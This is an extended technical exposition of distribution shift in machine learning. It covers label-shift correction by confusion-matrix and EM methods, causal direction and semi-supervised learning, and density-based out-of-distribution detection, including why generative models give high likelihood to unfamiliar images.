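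Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier whose training X-rays show the disease in 0.1 percent of patients. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5 percent. If the disease looks the same on an X-ray but has become more common, an ambiguous shadow is now more likely to be pneumonia. The classifier's predictions still reflect the old prevalence, so the true rate is probably above 5 percent. A correction that held $p(y\mid x)$ fixed would not fix this underestimate.

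### Causes and effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain why the direction of causation helps to decide between covariate shift and label shift. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. For example, the cell's machinery for splicing genes may work in much the same way in species with different genomes. A model that predicts splicing from a genome predicts an effect from its cause, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. A model that recognises handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so label shift is the natural assumption.

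This default can fail. For example, a virus can mutate and produce new symptoms, which changes $p(x\mid y)$. Lipton and colleagues note that neither assumption holds exactly if a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label. In many tasks, some inputs cause the label and others are caused by it. For example, exposure to a virus causes flu, and flu causes a fever. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) handles such cases by letting the distribution of the causes change while the mechanisms from causes to label and from label to effects stay fixed.

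Even without distribution shift, the direction of causation affects whether a classifier can benefit from semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled examples together. If $x$ causes $y$, Schölkopf and colleagues assume that $p(x)$ contains no information about $p(y\mid x)$, so extra inputs don't help. If $y$ causes $x$, the inputs are a mixture of the classes, so clusters among them may reveal the boundaries between classes.

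Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against published results. In seven regression datasets where the target caused some of the inputs, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give with seven datasets). In nine where the inputs caused the target, it usually helped little (p = 0.65). There were few datasets, and the researchers had to judge the causal direction of each one themselves. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

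### Estimating the new prevalence

Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones, and 10 percent of its training patients were sick. At a new hospital, it flags 48 percent of patients. Under label shift the two rates still hold, so the new prevalence $\pi$ satisfies

$$0.48=0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.48-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=0.40$$

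The hospital can then update individual predictions. The overall odds of being sick have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. A patient with a 25 percent chance under the original model (odds of 1:3) now has odds of 2:1, or 67 percent.

Suppose the disease has become harder to recognise and the true positive rate has fallen to 0.7, but nobody has noticed. With 40 percent of patients sick, the classifier flags 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 40 percent of them. The formula, which still uses the old true positive rate, gives (0.40 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 29 percent. This corrected estimate is worse than the raw share of flagged patients, which happened to be right.

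Weak classifiers give imprecise estimates even when label shift holds. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the flag rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two rates, gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the prevalence. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would rise to 16 points.

Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes. Let $\hat y$ be the classifier's answer, and define

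$$C_{ij}=p_0(\hat y=i,\,y=j),\qquad \mu_i=p^*(\hat y=i),\qquad w_j=\frac{p^*(y=j)}{p_0(y=j)}$$

The confusion matrix $C$ records how often each classifier answer occurs together with each true class, and developers estimate it from held-out training data. They find $\mu$, the share of each answer, by running the classifier on unlabelled deployment inputs. Label shift implies $\mu=Cw$, where $w$ holds the class weights, so $w=C^{-1}\mu$. Developers can then set any negative weight estimates to zero and retrain with each example's loss multiplied by the weight for its class.

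The method works because label shift, as Tasche notes, survives the reduction of each input to a single answer. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but $C$ must be invertible, and every class that occurs at deployment must also occur in training. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled ones and $k$ classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

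where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of $C$, approaches zero when the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. The number of input dimensions does not appear, since the method estimates only one weight per class.

### Expectation-maximisation

The confusion-matrix method discards the classifier's probabilities and keeps only its answers. Another method, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) traces to Saerens and colleagues, uses the probabilities. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables:

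1. Start with the training prevalence.
2. Use Bayes' rule to adjust every new patient's probability to the current prevalence.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prevalence stops changing.

Suppose the hospital has only the flag for each patient. At the training prevalence of 10 percent, a flagged patient has a 33 percent chance of being sick and an unflagged one a 1.4 percent chance. With 48 percent of patients flagged, the average chance is 16.7 percent, which EM takes as its new estimate of prevalence. The next two rounds give 24.0 and 30.2 percent, and the estimate settles at 40 percent, as before. With a full range of probabilities, EM can use more information than the flags contain, but it treats the classifier's outputs as the true $p_0(y\mid x)$, so its estimate depends on their calibration.

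González, Moreo and Sebastiani's *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compared how well such methods estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 Amazon product reviews. When that share differed from the training share by 50 percentage points, averaging the classifier's unadjusted probabilities gave a mean error of 16 points, and EM reduced it to between 2 and 3 points.

The result was different when González and colleagues trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both. Unadjusted averaging was off by 6.5 points, the confusion-matrix method by 14.7 and EM by 20. Lipton and colleagues had recommended their own correction as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold. These results count against treating any such correction as a safe default.

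### What unlabelled data can refute

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that generative assumptions are typically more testable than covariate shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that neither covariate shift nor label shift can be verified without labels from deployment. The two positions are compatible because unlabelled data can refute label shift but cannot confirm it.

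Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes:

$$p^*(x)=\sum_j p^*(y=j)\,p_0(x\mid y=j)$$

In the hospital example, the flag rate must therefore lie between 20 and 90 percent. If the classifier flagged only 10 percent of a large sample, something other than prevalence must have changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a more sensitive check. It reweights the training examples by the estimated $w$ and compares them with the new inputs, using the same kernel distance as kernel mean matching. A gap too large to be sampling error is evidence against label shift. Pictures from a new camera that darkens every image would probably fail this check.

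Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose the true positive rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 because two in seven sick patients now look exactly like healthy ones. With 40 percent of patients sick, the inputs have the same distribution as they would if 28.6 percent were sick and only prevalence had changed. No test on inputs can detect the difference, however much data it uses, even though the sick patients who look healthy are the ones a hospital would most want to know about.

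Data that fit label shift can fit covariate shift equally well. If the flag is the only input, covariate shift means flagged patients are still sick 33 percent of the time and unflagged ones 1.4 percent. The estimated prevalence is then 16.7 percent, the same as after the first round of EM, while label shift gives 40 percent. Choosing between these figures requires labels or knowledge of how the data arise. González and colleagues likewise conclude that no general method can reliably identify which kind of shift a system faces.

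Failing to reject the label shift assumption is also weak evidence for it when the data include outcomes. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) reports a p-value of 0.104 from a bootstrap test and treats this as support for the assumption. A test with little power would often give such a value even if the assumption were false.

A modest number of labels can be enough to answer some questions. Suppose a hospital confirms 50 cases of the disease and wants to know whether the classifier's true positive rate is 0.9 or 0.7. If it concludes 0.9 when the classifier flagged at least 41 of the cases, and 0.7 otherwise, it will be wrong about 2 percent of the time if the rate is 0.9 and 4 percent if it is 0.7. When outcomes arrive gradually, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a method for checking a proposed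 correction against each new outcome. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with the data, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

### When unlabelled data make a classifier worse

The corrections above learn how each class looks from labelled data. Generative semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled data for this, by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

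$$\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p_\theta(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\log p_\theta(x_j),\qquad p_\theta(x)=\sum_y p_\theta(x,y)$$

The second sum is the log marginal likelihood, called "marginal" because it adds up the probabilities of the input occurring with each possible label. It is higher when the model describes the inputs better, whether or not that helps to separate the classes.

Suppose the skin clinic describes each image by its brightness and the raggedness of the spot's border. Half the images come from a bright camera and half from a dark one, regardless of diagnosis, so brightness clusters around 3 and −3. Raggedness clusters around 1 for melanomas and −1 for moles. Both measurements vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1, and the two diagnoses are equally common. The model represents each class as one round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and only has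 to learn the two centres. It is misspecified because each class forms two clouds, one per camera.

With labelled images alone, both centres settle at a brightness of 0, one with a raggedness of 1 and the other with −1. The classifier then ignores brightness and gets 16 percent of images wrong, the lowest error rate possible with these measurements. But the cameras account for much more of the variation than the diagnoses do. Moving the centres to a brightness of 3 and −3, both with a raggedness of 0, raises the log-likelihood by an average of 3.6 per unlabelled image and lowers it by 5 per labelled one. Once there are more than about 1.4 unlabelled images for every labelled one, these centres fit the combined data better than the original ones. The model then separates images by camera instead of by diagnosis, and it misdiagnoses half the patients.

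In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) showed that unlabelled data can increase classification error even where more labelled data would reduce it, and traced the problem to bias. In the clinic's case, more unlabelled images make the estimated centres more precise, but the estimates settle on the wrong values.

The experiments behind the 2016 conclusion about generative models go back at least to 1994, when Bernard Merialdo trained a model to label English words with their parts of speech. Further training on unlabelled text helped when he had little hand-labelled text, but generally reduced accuracy when he had more. *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fox-Roberts and Rosten, 2014) still described the performance of semi-supervised learning as often disappointing, and proposed a version designed to be unbiased.

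A richer model of the clinic's images, with two clouds per class, could represent both the cameras and the diagnoses. Labelled images would then show which clouds belong to which diagnosis. But developers would have to anticipate the extra structure or use a model flexible enough to find it.

Label-shift estimation is less exposed to this failure because it keeps the class distributions fixed and fits only their proportions. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2025) studies label shift when some of the new inputs come from none of the known classes. He proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM computes, is robust to such inputs, in the sense that their effect on his error bound depends on how many there are, not on what they look like. The bound also depends on how well developers know the class distributions and how much those distributions differ.

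The simple formula shows the same pattern on a small scale. If 5 percent of the hospital's patients have an unfamiliar disease that the classifier always flags, and 40 percent of the others are sick, as before, the flag rate rises to 50.6 percent and the estimate to 44 percent. In the earlier example, the disguised patients are 11 percent of all patients and lower the estimate by 11 points.

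## Scoring unfamiliar inputs with a density model

A generative model of the inputs alone, $p(x)$, could flag unfamiliar images before a classifier labels them. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first suggesting that generative models could detect out-of-distribution inputs.

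### Bishop's threshold rule

The rule works as follows:

1. Fit a density model $p_\theta(x)$ to the training inputs, ignoring their labels.
2. Calculate the density of each input in a held-out sample, and choose a threshold $\lambda$ that, say, 95 percent of them exceed.
3. In use, pass an input to the classifier only if $p_\theta(x)>\lambda$. Otherwise, refuse to predict and refer the case to a person.

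With 10,000 held-out images, $\lambda$ is the 500th-lowest density. A threshold set on the training images would be too strict, because models usually give higher densities to images they trained on.

Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, describe a density model that learns from normal mammograms. Any region of a new image with low probability density under the model goes to an experienced clinician. Developers can build the model without images of tumours.

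The rule also needs no data from deployment, so it can be applied to the very first new patient, whereas importance weighting and Rejectron both require a batch of new inputs. According to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a separate filter like this works with any predictor, including one already in use. A density model also has to account for the whole input, while a classifier may use only part of it. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, imagine a classifier that solves its task using only an image's first pixel. That classifier would be confident about any image with a familiar first pixel.

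### What the rule assumes

The rule guarantees only that it will falsely flag about 5 percent of in-distribution inputs. Flagging 5 percent of inputs at random would meet the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't establish how many unfamiliar inputs the rule catches.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions hold 95 percent of any continuous distribution. For a standard normal variable, Bishop's rule accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96. Rejecting only the values between −0.063 and 0.063 would cause just as many false alarms. Preferring one region to the other requires an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs fall.

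Suppose a share $\rho$ of inputs are novel and have density $q(x)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\rho\,q(x)}{\rho\,q(x)+(1-\rho)\,p_0(x)}$$

If novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space, $q(x)$ is constant and the probability that an input is novel depends only on $p_0(x)$. Thresholding the density is then the best possible rule. For example, if inputs are single numbers between 0 and 10, $q(x)=0.1$. If 1 percent of inputs are novel, an input has a 1 percent chance of being novel where $p_0(x)=0.1$ and a 50 percent chance where $p_0(x)=0.001$.

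If all the novel inputs instead lie in an interval of width 0.2, their density there is 5. An input in that interval has a 34 percent chance of being novel even where $p_0(x)=0.1$, and an input outside it has no chance of being novel, however low $p_0(x)$ is. Bishop's rule would then accept the suspicious inputs and reject harmless ones. In general, the right score is the ratio $q(x)/p_0(x)$, but developers rarely know $q$ in advance.

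The rule also works only if familiar inputs occupy a small part of the input space. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this the concentration assumption. Even when it holds, an input with an unfamiliar meaning can lie close to familiar ones. In the paper's illustration, a white cat is more similar to a dog than to other cats in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Conversely, a rare breed of cat has a low density although it is still a cat. At the skin clinic, a basal cell carcinoma might pass as an ordinary spot while an unusual but harmless mole triggers an alarm.

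Low density is a useful warning only if predictions are unreliable where density is low. Bishop conjectured that a network's uncertainty about its output varies inversely with the density of the training inputs. The following year, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues tested this for regression in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. In the simplest case, a model divides the input space into bins and predicts the average training target in each. With $n$ examples in a bin and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, which is inversely proportional to the density because $n$ is proportional to it. They found a similar relation for smoother models, but only where data were plentiful, and there the noise in the targets matters much more than this uncertainty. Far from the data, uncertainty is still high but no longer follows this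 simple relation. They also found that if a model assumes equal noise everywhere, one isolated training example can make it confident throughout the surrounding region.

Classifiers also make many errors on familiar inputs. A melanoma in one patient can look identical to a mole in another, and if such spots are common, their images have a high density. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining in such cases ambiguity rejection, as opposed to novelty rejection. A filter that doesn't use the classifier typically handles only novelty, so a clinic would need another check for ambiguous cases, such as the classifier's probabilities.

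### How each kind of model produces a score

Bishop's rule needs a number for each input, and different generative models calculate it differently.

An **autoregressive model** treats an image as a sequence of pixel values $x_1,\dots,x_D$ and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

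PixelCNN, for example, can output a probability for each of the 256 possible values of the next pixel. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the actual pixel values gives the image's exact log-likelihood under the model.

A **variational autoencoder** (VAE) assumes that a short hidden code $z$ produces each image. Its decoder defines $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, and the density of an image is an average over all possible codes, $p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. This integral is usually too hard to compute, so an encoder $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ proposes likely codes for the image, and the model reports a lower bound:

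$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the proposed codes reproduce the image well, and the KL term penalizes unusual codes. The bound falls short of the true value by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's proposed distribution of codes and the correct distribution given the image. An unfamiliar image can therefore score low because the encoder handles it badly, even if the model's true density for it is high.

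A **normalizing flow** uses an invertible function $f$ to turn each image into a point $z=f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions, and trains $f$ so that these points follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. In one dimension, let $f(x)=(x-5)/2$. The standard normal density at $f(5)=0$ is 0.399 and $f$ has a slope of 0.5, so $p_\theta(5)=0.199$. This flow describes a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and 0.199 is its peak density.

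For images, the function must be flexible while its determinant stays easy to compute. A common building block, the affine coupling layer, splits the input into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$. It leaves $x_b$ alone and uses neural networks $s$ and $t$ to rescale and shift the other half:

$$z_a=e^{s(x_b)}\odot x_a+t(x_b),\qquad z_b=x_b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Since $x_b$ survives unchanged, it is easy to recompute $s$ and $t$ and undo the step. The log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(x_b)$. Stacking many such layers, and mixing the dimensions between them, gives a rich model.

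A **diffusion model** learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\varepsilon$, where a higher $t$ means more noise, and a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ tries to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. Its errors give a bound on the likelihood:

$$-\log p_\theta(x)\;\le\;c(x)+\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\big]$$

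Here the $w_t$ are fixed weights and $c(x)$ collects the terms for the two ends of the noise scale. Developers can use the whole bound as a score, or just the denoising error at chosen noise levels. Errors at low noise mostly reflect fine texture, while those at high noise reflect the picture's overall content.

The denoising error resembles an older score, the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains that a network which has learned to compress only familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Developers can threshold this error as they would a density, although it does not estimate one.

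Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, do not provide a likelihood directly.

### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so researchers usually divide by the number of dimensions $D$ and change the sign:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D}$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model gives the image a higher probability. A colour image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels has $D=3{,}072$ dimensions. If a model gave each of the 256 possible values in a dimension the same probability, every image would score 8 bits per dimension. A score of 3 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct values is 1/8.

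Flows assign densities to continuous inputs, whereas pixel values are whole numbers. Without a correction, a flow could earn an unlimited score by placing an infinitely narrow spike on each whole number. Developers prevent this by adding random noise $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. The average log-density is then a lower bound on the log-probability of the original image:

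$$\log P_\theta(x)=\log\int p_\theta(x+u)\,du\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[\log p_\theta(x+u)\big]$$

Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in likelihood. For a 3,072-dimensional image, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total, or a factor of about two billion in likelihood.

### The experiments of 2018

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether modern density models give lower likelihoods to unfamiliar images. They trained a version of Glow, a flow that OpenAI had published that year, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained a model on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and used the handwritten digits of MNIST as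 the unfamiliar images.

Both models rated the unfamiliar dataset as more likely than their own training data. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Own test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Images of a single constant value | 0.589 | 0.339 |
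| Random images | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 test images and house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the model gave a typical house number a density about $10^{994}$ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. A threshold that kept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images would therefore accept nearly all the house numbers.

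The models did reject random noise, which scored worse than the 8 bits of a model that assigns equal probability to every pixel value. But they gave their highest likelihoods to images of a single uniform colour, grey for CIFAR-10 and black for FashionMNIST. If the skin clinic's camera failed and produced blank images, a filter with this flaw would rate them as more normal than any real patient's image.

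Poor training is an unlikely explanation. The CIFAR-10 model was smaller than the original Glow, but its test score of 3.46 was close to the original's 3.35, and it produced good samples. Images of house numbers scored better than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models left the gap nearly unchanged.

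Besides Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues found the effect in RealNVP, an earlier flow, and in a PixelCNN and a VAE, for both pairs of datasets. PixelCNN computes its likelihood exactly, so the VAE's approximate bound cannot explain the effect in general. They did not test diffusion models.

Other datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers, CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet images. The difference was large for house numbers and modest for the two CIFAR datasets.

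Reversing the datasets removed the problem. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, as Bishop's rule requires, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to images of clothing. A developer who tested a density filter in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the part of the flow's formula that produced the high scores. For the CIFAR-10 model, house numbers had slightly lower values of $\log p_z(f(x))$ than photographs, as one would hope. But house numbers also had much higher log-determinants, which outweighed this difference. They seemed to score highly because they lie where the flow stretches space the most.

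To test this, the group trained a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers shift their inputs but do not rescale them. The remaining layers still stretch space, but by an amount that depends only on the model's weights, so the determinant is the same for every image and cannot affect their ranking. House numbers still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the effect does not require a varying determinant. The group's explanation instead involves how widely the pixel values of the two datasets vary.

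Choi and colleagues independently found in 2018 that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and that models trained on FashionMNIST assign higher likelihood to MNIST. Likelihood worked well in some of their tests of VAEs trained on MNIST, separating digits from clothing with an AUROC of 1.00 and from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was 0.84 for digits flipped left to right, though no score could reach 1 on this test because a flipped 0 or 8 often still looks like an ordinary digit. For inputs that the researchers had altered to fool the model, the AUROC was 0, meaning that every altered input received a higher likelihood than every genuine digit.

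## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood

Generative models have assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their own training photographs, although they were not trained on house numbers and do not generate them. Some explanations of this likelihood paradox concern what trained models learn, while others would apply even to a model that had the exact density of its training distribution.

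### Low variance and simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated a model's log-density by a quadratic function around a central image $x_0$. If the training distribution $p_0$ and an unfamiliar distribution $q$ both have mean $x_0$, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p_0})\big\}$$

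where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p_0}$ are the covariances of the two datasets. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so its second derivatives are negative. If the unfamiliar images vary less than the training images, the right-hand side is then positive, and the unfamiliar images score higher because they lie closer to the peak.

For the constant-volume version of Glow, the formula reduces to a weighted sum over the three colour channels. The house numbers vary less than the CIFAR-10 photographs in every channel, with variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 (brightness scaled from 0 to 1, variances summed over all pixels). The weights are squares and cannot be negative, so the formula predicts higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever parameters the model has learned. This fits the finding that the gap persisted throughout training and in an ensemble of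 five models.

The explanation also predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, should raise likelihoods, and it did for both datasets. But the quadratic approximation is crude, and Nalisnick and colleagues worked out the sign of the likelihood difference only for constant-volume flows. A rough calculation suggests that pixel variance explains only a small part of the difference. A model that treated all 3,072 values as independent normal variables with one common variance, matched to CIFAR-10, would give house numbers a log-likelihood about 270 nats per image higher than CIFAR-10 images. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With the ordinary Glow, the difference was about 2,290 nats.

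Variance ignores how pixels are arranged. An image that is black on the left and white on the right has the same pixel variance as one with the same pixels scattered at random, but it is much simpler. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, credit Serrà and colleagues with showing that simpler images, meaning those that a general compressor such as PNG shrinks more, get higher likelihoods. This makes sense because an ideal compressor based on a model needs $-\log_2 P_\theta(x)$ bits to store an image. A pixel that is easy to predict from its neighbours takes few bits, whatever the image shows.

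*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) focuses on the background. An image's log-likelihood is a sum over its pixels, and the object may cover only a few of them. If 900 of 1,024 pixels are background and each takes 1 bit less than usual to encode, the other 124 could each take 7 bits more and the image would still have a higher likelihood than a typical familiar one.

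### What flows learn about neighbouring pixels

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) and a paper by Schirrmeister and colleagues from the same year traced the problem to the design of the flows. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), both papers found that convolutional flows, which apply the same small filters all over an image, overemphasise fine local features and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Adjacent pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, so a flow that has learned this from images of animals and vehicles can also predict the pixels in an image of a house number well.

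A model's architecture and training both affect whether it gives unfamiliar images high likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The new model detected the unfamiliar images in the problematic pairs of datasets better, but gave worse likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that a flow can learn to give low density to particular unfamiliar images if training penalises high density on them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, did the same with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, without worsening its likelihoods on familiar images. These models can therefore represent a density that is low on those unfamiliar images, but ordinary training does not find one.

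Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found that flows turn unfamiliar images into noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture. The standard normal density of a noise vector depends only on its Euclidean length. A vector whose neighbouring entries rise and fall together therefore gets the same density as a vector of equal length with unrelated entries, even though that pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

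In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) also attribute the problem to computing likelihood over pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the features that a pretrained encoder extracts from images, and found that its likelihood could compete with leading detectors. An encoder's features can omit much of the fine detail that dominates a likelihood over pixels. But the result also depends on what the encoder learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show that likelihood would work without a pretrained encoder.

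### Entropy

The entropy $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$ measures how spread out a distribution is. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from the identity $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)-H(q)$. Subtracting the same expression for $p_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_\theta]=\big[H(p_0)-H(q)\big]-\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

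The second bracket measures how much worse the model fits the unfamiliar data. It lowers their likelihood, as Bishop's rule requires. But the first bracket can outweigh it if the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy.

Unfamiliar inputs can receive higher likelihood than training inputs even when the model matches the training distribution exactly ($p_\theta=p_0$). Suppose each training input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, and the unfamiliar inputs differ only in that each value has a variance of 0.8 instead of 1. The unfamiliar inputs have 343 nats less entropy, and their KL divergence from the training distribution is only 36 nats, so their average log-likelihood is 307 nats higher than that of the training inputs.

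A higher average log-likelihood for unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that most of them have higher log-likelihoods than most familiar inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often this happens. If the difference between a random unfamiliar log-likelihood and a random familiar one has mean $\mu>0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is positive with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\mu=307$ and $\sigma=50$, so the unfamiliar input has the higher log-likelihood at least 97 percent of the time, and the AUROC is at most 0.03.

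Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the idea by adding random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy. They scored the noisy images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on the celebrity faces of CelebA. The AUROC started very low and approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice.

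This result is strong evidence that the paradox has little to do with what an image shows, but weaker evidence that entropy explains it. Noise also disrupts the smooth relation between neighbouring pixels, so the explanation based on local correlations predicts the same drop in likelihood. Noise can change the KL term in the equation as well as the entropy, and the experiment did not measure them separately.

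### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain why the models never generate house numbers despite assigning them such a high density. The probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with a very high density can still have a negligible probability if its volume is small enough.

They illustrate the point with a three-dimensional model that has two components. The main component is a flat disc, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a needle, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and it produces only a small share $\delta$ of the samples. The density is higher at the needle's centre than at the disc's when $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.001$,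 the density at the needle's centre is ten times as high, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

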